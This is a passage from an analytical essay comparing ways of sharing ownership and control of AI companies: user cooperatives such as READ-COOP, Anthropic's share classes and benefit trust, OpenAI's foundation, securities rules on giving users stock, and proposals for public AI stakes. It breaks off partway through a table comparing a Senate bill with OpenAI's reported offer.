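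But the model's developer has already decided what data to train on, how much energy to use and which behavior to reward. Schneider admits that the Inference Cooperative's models are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy", and hopes that greater buying power will let the cooperative demand better ones. For now it has little leverage, because the developer of a free open-weights model loses no revenue if the cooperative switches to another. If the developer stopped releasing new models, the cooperative could keep running an old one, but it would gradually fall behind.

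*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) divides the resources a community could hold in common into data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. The Inference Cooperative gets its models and computing power from outside developers and providers, and its members govern the service that connects them to those resources. By Scholz and Esposito's standard, the members are still tenants, although they choose the developers and providers together.

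Users may have to choose between a small say in a company that trains models and full control of a cooperative that only runs models trained by others. Suppose they object to a chatbot that flatters people. A cooperative with 10% of the developer's shares could press the board to change the training, but would probably lose if investors disagreed. A cooperative that only runs models could switch to a less flattering one the same week, if someone had released one. I expect this second kind of cooperative to handle complaints about price, privacy or the choice of model better, but the companies that train the most advanced models would still decide what those models can do.

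### READ-COOP trains its own models

READ-COOP, the Austrian cooperative that runs Transkribus, shows that members can own a business that trains AI. Terras, Anzinger and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence cooperative*, searched for a year and found no other cooperative that openly developed and hosted its own AI platform for others to use. Their case study is detailed, but it is an insider account, since its nine authors include all five people who sat on READ-COOP's board in October 2024. Outside evidence is limited, and Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos (2025), in *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that there is little research on cooperatives and AI.

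The European Commission funded the original Transkribus technology, putting €10.6 million into two university research projects between 2013 and 2019. By early 2019 Transkribus had 20,000 registered users and could read handwriting with fewer than 5% of characters wrong. Its developers estimated that recreating the training data alone would cost €2–3 million. The grant ended on June 30, 2019, and the founders set up READ-COOP the next day to keep the service going.

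READ-COOP's founders chose the European Cooperative Society, a legal form for cooperatives whose members come from more than one EU country. It requires at least five founders and €30,000 in capital. READ-COOP raised its first money from members' shares and large transcription contracts, including work for the Dutch and Finnish national archives. For the first few months, the University of Innsbruck's innovation company helped with working space and technical infrastructure. The cooperative aims to make a profit but, according to its *Join us, become part of the revolution of handwritten text recognition*, doesn't distribute any to members.

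Voting departs somewhat from the usual rule of one vote per member. An individual pays €250 for a share and gets one vote, however many more shares they buy. An institution pays €1,000 for four shares and gets one vote, and it can have up to five votes if it buys a total of 20 shares for €5,000. A national library can therefore have five times as many votes as a historian, but it can't buy control. Members can sell shares back to the cooperative. Günter Mühlberger, who led the founding, wrote in the original plan that such shares change hands only at face value, so nobody can speculate on them.

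In October 2024, READ-COOP had 227 members in 30 countries. Individuals made up 45% of the members and owned 10% of the shares, while universities, libraries and archives owned 56%. Individuals together held between a seventh and just under half of the votes, depending on how many votes the institutions had bought.

Most people who use Transkribus don't own any of it. It had 235,000 user accounts at the time, or about a thousand for every member. Some members are universities whose staff and students use the service, which narrows the gap in representation. But users who haven't joined can't take part in members' meetings or discussions. Full member ownership can leave most users as ordinary customers, much as most of Mondragon's workers are ordinary employees.

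### Who pays and what members decide

Members' money is a small part of READ-COOP's finances. If most individual members hold a single share, the ownership figures imply roughly 1,000 shares in total, worth about €250,000 at face value. That is a little over 2% of what the European Commission spent on the technology. Annual membership fees would come to about €38,000, which might pay for one of the cooperative's 36 staff.

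Most of its income therefore has to come from customers. In October 2020, Transkribus began charging for credits to process documents, and it also sells subscriptions and takes on large contracts. The case study gives no revenue total, but it shows that the budget was tight. READ-COOP reduced its workforce slightly in early 2024, which brought staff costs down from 85% of turnover to 70%.

READ-COOP says its general meeting of members has the final say. Members vote on its statutes, policies and finances, while a board of two to five directors manages the business. At least two directors must be employees. READ-COOP consulted members before it changed its prices and moved from desktop software to a web service, and it tests designs for new features with them.

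These consultations probably make the product better, but a well-run company might do the same. Terras and colleagues don't report the outcome of any particular vote, so their study can't show whether members have ever overruled the board. Attendance at the annual meeting fell from 62% of members in 2020 to 29% in 2025, as membership grew from 55 to 255.

A 2023 survey of READ-COOP members gives some idea of what they want, although only 34 replied and most were early supporters. Seven said they had joined for the discount, and just three mentioned influencing the cooperative's direction. Yet 27 thought their relationship with READ-COOP differed significantly from their relationship with other technology providers, though one said that members' meetings could feel like marketing events.

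### What members gain from training

READ-COOP's members can influence training because they own much of the material needed for it. An archive that has paid experts to transcribe its records can share those transcriptions, and the resulting model reads the rest of the archive's collection more accurately. Members including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch National Archives supplied 18 million words for a Dutch model released in February 2024, which misreads about 4.9% of characters. Members of a chatbot cooperative would find it much harder to supply the general knowledge a large language model needs.

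Transkribus first relied on recognition engines from universities in Rostock and Valencia. READ-COOP now has its own, which it adapted from an existing model called TrOCR. Even this counterexample started from other people's research, but its members own a business that can change the model itself. The cooperative has also moved its storage and computing off the University of Innsbruck's systems. Transkribus now owns its full stack, according to Co-op News, so it comes much closer to Scholz and Esposito's ideal than the Inference Cooperative does.

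Member ownership hasn't made the technology open. Users can export their transcriptions and training data, but they can use the 230 shared models only within Transkribus. Like a conventional company, the cooperative keeps its core code and models private because it fears that a larger AI company would copy them and take its customers. Some members complained about this in the survey.

Terras believes others could copy the model if they had public development money, an engaged community, a large market and volunteer labour. Archives and historians share a well-defined task, and many of their institutions expect to need it done for decades. Users of a general chatbot want help with everything from homework to software, so they would have less in common when deciding what to train.

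Public money might make up for some of this. In *The Other AI*, Andi (2026) points to the rural electric cooperatives that spread across the United States after the Rural Electrification Act of 1936 and now serve 42 million people. Members can evidently own expensive infrastructure if a government helps finance it. A government could also train a model itself, as Switzerland's public universities did with Apertus, and leave cooperatives to serve it. The universities used a national supercomputing center with nearly 11,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026). Under this arrangement, members would depend on public institutions instead of companies for training, and could try to influence that training as citizens.

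READ-COOP's owners are well protected against a takeover because all of them would have to agree to a sale. The same protection could hurt them in a crisis. Terras and colleagues acknowledge that general-purpose language models are getting better at reading handwriting and now challenge Transkribus's position. If READ-COOP lost enough customers to these models, it couldn't easily sell a stake to an investor and would have to ask its members to buy more shares.

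## The case for a public benefit corporation controlled by trustees or founders

READ-COOP's members keep control by making it hard for outsiders to buy in, but this may leave them short of money. OpenAI and Anthropic have taken more money from investors than any cooperative has tried to raise, while trying to stop those investors from deciding how the companies develop AI. Both are public benefit corporations (PBCs), and neither gives its users a vote. A nonprofit foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, while a trust and the founders divide that power at Anthropic.

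### Why users might be the wrong people to decide

A food co-op's decisions mostly affect the people who shop there, so it makes sense to put them in charge. But an advanced AI model can harm people who have never used it, such as office workers it replaces or patients at a hospital that criminals hack with its help. Anthropic has warned that its AI could one day cure cancer or kill up to 8 billion people, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). If that is even roughly right, the company's customers would poorly represent everyone its AI could affect.

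Customers may also want things that are bad for other people. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly powerful for cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Many subscribers presumably wanted to use it. A cooperative of those subscribers might still have voted to wait, but its members would have received most of the benefit of an early release and faced only part of the risk.

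Investors have a similar conflict, with more money involved. The labs argue that investors should supply capital and share in the profits, while people bound to a mission choose who runs the company. Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that this arrangement could lead to decisions against its financial interests, even in the long term, and could reduce the value of their shares. It also asked them not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms", according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026).

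This is a better argument for disinterested trustees than for founders. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The company's case for giving them control rests mainly on who they are. It calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would greatly reduce their conflict of interest but still leave them with about $30 billion in total.

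The people at risk don't choose the trustees or the founders either. The labs have a good reason not to give users full control, but that reason doesn't rule out giving them some. A cooperative with a tenth of the votes could speak for users without being able to force the release of a dangerous model.

### Who elects Anthropic's board

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18, 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. The public can buy only one of the company's five classes of common stock. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that US companies file before they list, the company describes the classes as follows:

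| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but together no more than 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
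| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of any directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The founders' single Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote on these matters however much new stock Anthropic issues, as Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). A cooperative's ordinary shares would not be protected from being diluted by new stock.

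Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6% of the total vote, or about 11% for all seven, according to Financial Express. If they all voted the same way, they would have about 61% of the general vote while owning about 10% of the company.

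A cooperative that bought a tenth of the Class A shares would have about 5% of the general vote, and it would normally lose to the founders however other shareholders voted. But if a majority of the founders can't agree, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. For example, if one founder had left and the other six split three to three on a shareholder proposal, the Class A holders would decide it, and a 10% block could change the outcome.

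The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to keep Anthropic to its public purpose. It has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed to go public. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The trustees elect their own successors (loops, *Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026), so no outside group can vote them out the way a cooperative's members can replace its board.

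Anthropic's trust probably needs the founders' agreement to fill a majority of the company's seven board seats. The trust elects three directors, and the founders and other shareholders elect another three, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

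Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to sit on a nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. It is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its seven founders, on the committee. The trust's power to elect most of the board has thus helped a founder gain some influence over whom the trust chooses as a director.

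The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and they have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could advise against it. They could also replace the directors they control, and a new majority could then stop the release or dismiss the chief executive. Replacing directors would probably work against a policy that lasted for years, but it might be too slow to stop a single release.

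### How the founders and the trust could lose control

The founders' power ends if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them are members of the company that holds the Class F share. A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares, or being removed for cause. The draft that The Straits Times describes also counts the founders' successors, so the Class F share could outlast the original seven founders.

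Founders can give shares to charity without giving up control. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say over the Class F vote. Supporters can point out that someone with so little left to gain has less reason to chase profit. But the founders would also have less to lose from a bad decision, and the other shareholders couldn't outvote them.

Once the Class F share is gone, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms. Companies have often used staggered terms to make hostile takeovers harder, because a buyer has to win elections over several years to replace the whole board. Staggered terms would also give a cooperative fewer chances to elect a director after the founders left.

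The trust's Class T share has no expiry date, but the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the filing. The employees would use their Class E votes, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have promised to give up the most money have the most weight. But the founders and employees have careers at the company and often a large personal stake in it, so a trust that tried to slow Anthropic down would depend on the tolerance of people whom the delay might hurt.

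Class E expires with Class F, so the trust would become harder to overrule after most of the founders leave. thezvi expects the trust would then run Anthropic. Nobody can predict when the trust would get its fullest control, and it could be long after the company has made its most important decisions about advanced AI.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission gets the Class T share. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Under the charter in force before the listing, shareholders could turn the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes. The trust's own terms are harder to judge because the agreement that governs it was not public as of October 2026. loops suspected that the agreement lets a large majority of shareholders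 dissolve the trust.

### A foundation that owns shares in OpenAI

OpenAI's arrangement looks more like a cooperative-corporate hybrid, because the body meant to protect the mission also owns part of the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a business arm that the nonprofit controlled, with a cap on how much investors and employees could earn. In late 2024, it proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Researchers and legal scholars, including three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block it.

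By September 2025, OpenAI planned instead for the nonprofit to keep control of a new PBC and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025). Bret Taylor, who chaired OpenAI's board, described the stake as a way to give the nonprofit more money for its charitable work as the company grew. He also said the change would let OpenAI raise the capital it needed.

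OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the PBC and the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held about 27% but had no matching power over the board. Both stakes have probably shrunk since then, because any new shares that OpenAI sells dilute the existing owners.

The attorneys general didn't oppose the final version after OpenAI agreed to several conditions. On safety and security questions, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

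These conditions give the public a kind of representative. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, who can supervise charities and take them to court. But voters choose an attorney general for many reasons, and a ChatGPT user in France or India has no vote in either state. Anthropic has no charity above it, so an attorney general would probably find it harder to intervene there.

The Foundation's shares also give it a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trust lacks. If OpenAI delays a profitable model, the Foundation may have less to spend on health research or other charitable work, so its directors could sincerely believe that a higher share price serves humanity. A user cooperative with shares in an AI company would have a similar conflict, because its members might want both a safer model and a larger dividend.

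The Foundation's legal structure is close to what advocates of the hybrid want. The Foundation holds a minority of the stock on behalf of a wider group and has far more control than that stake alone would give it. The main difference is that it has no members, so humanity can't elect or dismiss its directors. Members of the Inference Cooperative can dismiss their general manager, though they have no shares in any AI developer.

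### Who can enforce a public benefit

A PBC's directors must balance shareholders' returns, the company's public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight each should get, so directors can usually defend a decision that favors any one of the three. Anthropic's stated public benefit, to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good, is also broad.

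Users and members of the public can't sue to enforce this duty, however much a decision harms them. Shareholders can sue only if they hold enough shares, alone or together. The threshold is usually given as 2% of the company's shares or, for a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

A cooperative should check the current statute before relying on these figures, but the gap between them is large. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so 2% of it would have cost about $26 billion. A cooperative with 10,000 members would need $2.6 million from each member to buy that much, but only $200 from each to reach the $2 million alternative.

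OpenAI is still private, so a cooperative would have to own the full 2% to sue. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment, which would make that stake worth about $25 billion. A user cooperative has no realistic chance of raising that much. The Paypers also expects OpenAI to list as early as 2027. If it does, a cooperative could sue with shares worth about as much as a small business loan.

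Winning would be much harder. Suppose Anthropic's directors let the company train Claude on users' private conversations, and the board minutes show that nobody discussed how this might harm users. A cooperative above the threshold could argue that the directors never balanced the users' interests. But if the directors had discussed the harm and decided that a better model was worth it, a court would probably leave the decision alone.

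A lawsuit might still give a cooperative some influence, because companies dislike having their directors questioned about how they made a decision. Members would first have to persuade the cooperative's own board to sue, just as they would to request the minutes.

Anthropic has also said that its trust agreement lets groups of shareholders enforce the trust if they have held enough stock for long enough. A cooperative that never sells its shares might easily meet the time requirement, but it couldn't know how much stock it would need without seeing the agreement's terms.

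A company can also give up its PBC status. Elon Musk's xAI, the developer of the Grok models, started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law and dropped the status the following year. At other companies, whoever has enough votes to change the charter can usually drop it too. At Anthropic, no such change could pass a general shareholder vote without the founders' support.

### Whether the structure changes what a lab does

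In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, the legal scholar Gad Weiss examines these arrangements and doubts that they protect the public. He thinks they should pass two tests. They must make a company take safety and ethics more seriously than it otherwise would, and they must not make it so difficult to raise money and hire people that society loses more than it gains.

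Weiss's main objection is that formal control can give little power to people who depend on someone else's money or computers. Even trustees who care only about the public might give in to investors if the alternative were to watch the company fail. OpenAI came close to this in November 2023, when its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors had no duty to increase profits and could legally dismiss him. But Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity, pressed for his return. He was back in five days, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

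Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing couldn't happen there. Anthropic's directors have to weigh shareholders' interests, which might make them less likely to alarm investors. That would be more reassuring to investors than to people who want the board to be able to stop the company.

Anthropic's suppliers have a good deal of informal power over it. Amazon and Google hold nonvoting Class N shares, but Anthropic has agreed to spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud computing and $111 billion on Google's, according to Wall Street Journal figures quoted by thezvi. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, even if the trust makes it slow down. But The Irish Times reports that Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its listing and expects to sell no more stock for the foreseeable future. It is therefore much less vulnerable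 than OpenAI was in 2023 to investors who threaten to withhold money.

Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from a lack of competence. An outside trustee may have no financial reason to ignore a danger and still miss it, because they know far less about the technology than the engineers and founders do. Anthropic lists AI safety among the kinds of expertise its trustees should have, but the four trustees it named at the time of the filing are better known for their work in health, economics, national security and physics. thezvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A user cooperative's directors would probably know even less about how a model could go wrong, although they might notice sooner when one became less useful or more expensive.

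He is skeptical of profit caps too, such as the one OpenAI used before its restructuring. A cap matters only to investors who mainly want profits from their shares. Big technology companies often invest to get early access to a new technology or to find customers for their cloud services, so they can benefit even if their shares pay very little. A cap may also make investors less willing to give up money now for a safer product that could be worth more later.

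The point about strategic investors also applies to user cooperatives. Their members would care about the company's prices and products as well as its dividends, so a cooperative might accept lower profits in return for a cheaper subscription. Ordinary shareholders would have the same reason to distrust it that Weiss has to distrust the technology companies.

Weiss thinks PBC status adds little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly explain how it will help shareholders in the long run, and courts rarely question that explanation. I think this is right about what directors may do, but PBC status matters more when no such explanation is available, for instance if directors wanted to permanently abandon a profitable product because it was dangerous to outsiders. Even then, PBC status would allow them to abandon it but wouldn't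 normally require them to.

In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet, Google's parent, is a traditional corporation. OpenAI moved from a nonprofit to a capped-profit business and then to a PBC, and Anthropic is a PBC with a trust. All three have said they want to benefit humanity, but Lévesque concludes that they all resolve tensions between their mission and their finances in favor of the money. She attributes this to the cost of AI, which gave OpenAI and Anthropic strong reasons to satisfy investors. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, and Anthropic had raised over $30 billion by September 2025.

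These companies behave less differently than one would expect if structure made a big difference, but three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same customers, staff and chips, which would push them toward similar choices whoever controlled them. A trust's main effect might also be to rule out plans that the public never hears about. Lévesque's comparison is a good reason not to trust a company just because of its legal form, but it can't show how Anthropic would have behaved without its trust.

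Anthropic's defenders can point out that it limited access to Mythos Preview and that it chose to use its computing power for research and safety rather than develop image and video generators. Both decisions probably cost it some revenue. Neither is very strong evidence for the structure, because an ordinary company might also restrict a tool that could help hackers or concentrate on the products it does best. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Head Topics that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

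Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, and around half of the institutions that asked for shares got none. This weakens Weiss's warning that unusual structures could scare off investors, who will evidently accept very little control if they expect the company to grow fast enough. His warning is more plausible for most startups, which have much less to offer.

Investors in technology companies are also used to giving founders the votes. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Most such companies have no trust and no stated duty to humanity. Founder control may protect a mission, but founders also like it for ordinary business reasons, so we can't tell from the Class F share alone which purpose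 it will serve.

### Votes for people who aren't investors

People who use Claude or ChatGPT have no vote in the company that makes it. Both developers have consulted members of the public about how their models should behave, but the developers decide what to do with the answers. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), from a newsletter written for users, points out that neither paying for a subscription nor buying shares would change who makes the decisions.

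Anthropic has already given special votes to people for reasons other than investment. Employees can vote on certain matters through Class E, and the trustees can elect directors through a share that will never pay them anything. The company could in principle issue a cooperative of its users a similar share that carries the right to elect one director or block a particular kind of change. The cooperative wouldn't need to raise billions of dollars, and later sales of stock wouldn't dilute its rights.

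The founders would have to agree, because they can defeat a proposal that goes to a general shareholder vote. They might agree if users offered something in return, such as the steady payments and product testing that Wiener expects a cooperative to provide. A small startup could find those very useful, but Anthropic, with $230 billion in the bank and plenty of customers, has much less reason to give up a board seat.

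## The case for giving shares to individuals or to a public fund

An AI company that wanted to share ownership could give shares directly to its users instead of to a cooperative. People who hold shares directly can sell them, leave them to their children and vote them without a cooperative's permission. They can also collect any gain in the shares' value by selling. In the earlier example of a cooperative whose AI shares rose fiftyfold, a member who left might get back only the $100 they had paid in. If they had bought $100 of shares directly, they could have sold them for $5,000.

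The United States has begun to do something like this for children. Trump Accounts, which opened in July 2026, are investment accounts for Americans under 18. Elon Musk has promised every American child one share of SpaceX, which merged with his AI company xAI earlier in the year. Mint's *Trump thanks ‘legendary’ friend Elon Musk for pledging SpaceX shares* puts the gift at about $10.7 billion, or $146 a child. The investor Brad Gerstner wants everybody to own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI too, according to Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions*. That would be easier with Anthropic, because OpenAI is still private and the US Treasury's *Treasury and IRS to Accept Philanthropic Stock Contributions for Trump Accounts* (2026) limits stock donations to publicly traded shares.

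Rich shareholders make these gifts from stock they already own. Uber and Airbnb found that a private company must satisfy the markets regulator, the SEC, before it can issue new shares to its users.

### What Uber and Airbnb asked for

Airbnb and Uber both wrote to the SEC in the autumn of 2018, before either had gone public. Airbnb wanted to give shares to its hosts, and Uber to its drivers and couriers.

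A company that gives shares away may still have to register them, because the law may treat the gift as a sale if the company expects work or loyalty in return. Private companies usually pay their staff in stock under an exemption from registration called Rule 701. Olshan's *Airbnb Proposes Unique New Class of Sharing Economy Participant* explains that the rule covers employees, directors and certain consultants, and limits how much stock a company can award in 12 months.

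Drivers and hosts didn't qualify for the exemption. The law firm Pillsbury traces this to 1999, when the SEC narrowed the exemption for people outside the payroll to those who did work that an employee would traditionally do and had it as their main source of income. Someone who drives for Uber at weekends fails that test. Uber argued that a substantial financial relationship should be enough if drivers could see key financial information and the company wasn't trying to raise money from them. It avoided describing drivers as anything like employees, probably because it was defending their status as independent contractors elsewhere.

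Airbnb's *Request for Comment on Concept Release on Compensatory Securities Offerings and Sales* (2018) proposed a new exemption with strict conditions. Hosts could not choose cash instead of shares, and shares could make up no more than half of what they received through Airbnb over two years. They could not sell the shares until Airbnb listed or changed hands, though they could leave them to someone in a will. Airbnb reasoned that hosts who had no choice were not making an investment decision, so they needed little of the information investors get. The conditions would protect hosts from a bad bargain, but they would also take away, possibly for years, the freedom to sell that makes direct shares attractive.

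Two years later, the SEC (2020) proposed to let companies pay some platform workers partly in equity. Shares could have made up at most 15% of a worker's annual pay, and no more than $75,000 over three years. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the commissioners split 3–2 and that the scheme would have lasted five years. The proposal does not appear to have become a rule.

Airbnb's hosts got something smaller, a "directed share program" for certain hosts when the company listed on the stock market in December 2020, according to Airbnb's *Request for Comment on Proposed Temporary Rules to Include Certain “Platform Workers”* (2021). Such a program normally lets selected people buy shares at the offering price, so a host needed savings to take part. Uber reportedly made a similar offer to its longest-serving drivers when it listed in 2019, along with cash bonuses they could spend on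 the shares. A smaller ride-hailing company, Juno, had promised its drivers equity from the start and then dropped the plan as too difficult (Axios' *Airbnb asks SEC to let it give hosts equity* (2018)).

### What stops an AI company from doing it

Chatbot users would have a weaker claim to an exemption for compensation than drivers do, because most of them pay the company or use its product for free. Even the exemption Airbnb wanted would not have covered them, because it applied only to marketplaces that earn much of their revenue from commissions on outsiders' sales of goods or services. An AI company could more plausibly use Rule 701 for people it pays to write training examples, if that work is their main income.

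Under the rules Airbnb described, a private company must also register a class of shares and begin reporting publicly once it has more than 2,000 holders of record, or 500 who are not accredited investors (roughly, people who are wealthy or have professional knowledge of investing). Airbnb, which had over five million listings, told the SEC that a new exemption would be of no practical use unless the count excluded hosts who received shares. A company that awarded more than $10 million of stock under Rule 701 also had to give recipients recent financial statements, which in practice meant preparing them every quarter if the awards were continuous.

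A cooperative counts as a single holder, which can help a company stay under this limit. But the SEC can count the people behind a holder if a company uses that arrangement mainly to avoid the limit. The cooperative must also make sure its own memberships don't count as securities.

The SEC may make private shares easier to buy. ArentFox Schiff's *SEC Issues Statement on 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reports that the agency is considering a wider definition of "accredited investor". This would help people who have money to invest, but a company would still need a legal way to give stock to everyone else.

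Listing removes much of the legal problem. Anthropic already reports to the public, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy a share, which cost about $97 at the end of its first day of trading. It could register more shares and give one to each of 10 million users. The law is therefore a much better explanation of why OpenAI hasn't given its users shares than of why Anthropic hasn't. At the first-day price, the gift would be worth $970 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the company. The users would own real property but have very little influence, even if they all voted the same way.

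### Equity for the people whose work trains the models

In 2021, a few months after founding Anthropic, the company's leaders considered a different group of owners, the people whose writing, pictures and other work train AI models. An internal memo, "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers", proposed paying them. The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over the company's use of books. *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from RadicalxChange, a group that promotes new forms of shared ownership, describes the memo in detail.

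The memo, whose author is unnamed, proposed treating a trained model as a kind of company. Everyone who supplied data would hold equity in proportion to their contribution and receive part of the profits. Companies would grant this equity voluntarily at first, and the practice might later become a norm and then a legal right. Margin notes show that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, took the idea seriously. He thought the industry might reach such a settlement anyway, but only after a lot of hatred and threats, and he hoped that proposing it at the start could avoid them.

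No AI company has publicly proposed it in the five years since, according to RadicalxChange. The essay attributes this to competition. A lab that gave away part of its models would be at a disadvantage against rivals that train on the same material for free. The people who supply the data can't easily force a lab to do this, because one illustrator has no bargaining power against a company that already has her pictures, and antitrust law discourages illustrators from joining together to demand a price.

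Whether a company could afford to give data equity on its own depends on how much it gave. If Anthropic gave 1% of its stock to 100 million contributors, each would get about $130 at the company's first-day value of $1.3 trillion, and other shareholders' stakes would shrink by only about 1%. But the memo proposed equity in proportion to contribution, and since a model can't exist without training data, contributors might reasonably ask for far more than 1%. A lab that gave away a third of its profits while its competitors gave nothing would have much less to spend on chips and researchers. RadicalxChange's argument is convincing for a share that large, but it doesn't explain why no lab has tried a small one.

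The essay's remedy is an antitrust exemption that would let rights holders bargain together, with binding arbitration if talks fail. Congress gave farmers a similar exemption in 1922, when the Capper-Volstead Act allowed their cooperatives to negotiate prices jointly. The Trump administration, in its AI framework, also urges Congress to let rights holders negotiate as a group. A similar bill for news publishers has repeatedly passed a Senate committee without reaching a full Senate vote.

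Someone would still have to work out who had contributed what. AI companies argue that valuing each piece of data would cost more than the data is worth. RadicalxChange points to a paper by Glen Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez, who think rough estimates for whole groups would be enough. Researchers can measure how a model's performance improves with more data, which helps to show how much money the data has earned. That money could then be divided according to each source's share of the training mix. If a lab owed contributors $1 billion and medical articles made up 2% of the mix, their authors would share $20 million. They would then have to divide it among themselves, which a cooperative could do.

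The memo's choice to give people equity in a model could also disappoint them. Like a licence to a single model, that equity might be worth little once the developer replaced the model. Shares in the developer, or in a cooperative that owned such shares, would last longer.

### Would people keep their shares?

RadicalxChange supports equity for data producers but opposes giving the wider public shares that individuals can sell. It cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave citizens a claim on state companies. By its account, well-placed buyers bought ordinary people's shares cheaply within weeks, corrupt auctions followed, and a few oligarchs ended up owning the economy. RadicalxChange concludes that an institution should hold the public's stake on everyone's behalf, and that the stake should be hard for the institution to sell.

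This account combines two episodes. From 1992 to 1994, Russians received vouchers, which they could sell for cash, put into investment funds or exchange for shares. Many people did sell cheaply or lose their vouchers in funds that failed, and the managers and workers of the companies acquired much of the stock. The most notorious auctions came in 1995, under a scheme called "loans for shares". The government borrowed from banks and pledged its stakes in some of the country's most valuable oil and metals companies as collateral. It didn't repay the loans, and the bankers got the companies at very low prices.

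The vouchers are good evidence that people who need money will sell an asset whose value they can't judge. The auctions are evidence that collective ownership isn't enough to prevent this kind of loss, because the state already held those shares on behalf of the public and gave them up. A collective owner prevents a collapse like Russia's only if the people who run it can't sell to their friends. READ-COOP's rule that every member must agree to a sale is much stronger protection than a government's promise not to sell.

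Direct shares can also come with some protection against early selling. Money in a Trump Account generally stays invested until the child grows up, and Airbnb wanted to prevent hosts from selling before it went public. An AI company could give users shares that they can't sell for ten years. This would prevent an early rush to sell, and users could still eventually get the full value of their shares, which a cooperative wouldn't normally give them. But after ten years they could sell to anyone, and users as a group would probably own less and less of the company over time.

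### Half the stock or a twentieth of it

American politicians and AI executives spent much of 2026 discussing whether the government should hold AI shares for the public. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would take half the stock of large AI companies, and his staff summarized its terms in *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Two weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government a 5% stake (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*).

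| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's reported offer |
|---|---|---|
| Stake | Half of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales | 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps of other leading US developers |
| Holder | A new fund within the US Treasury | A government body similar to a sovereign wealth fund |
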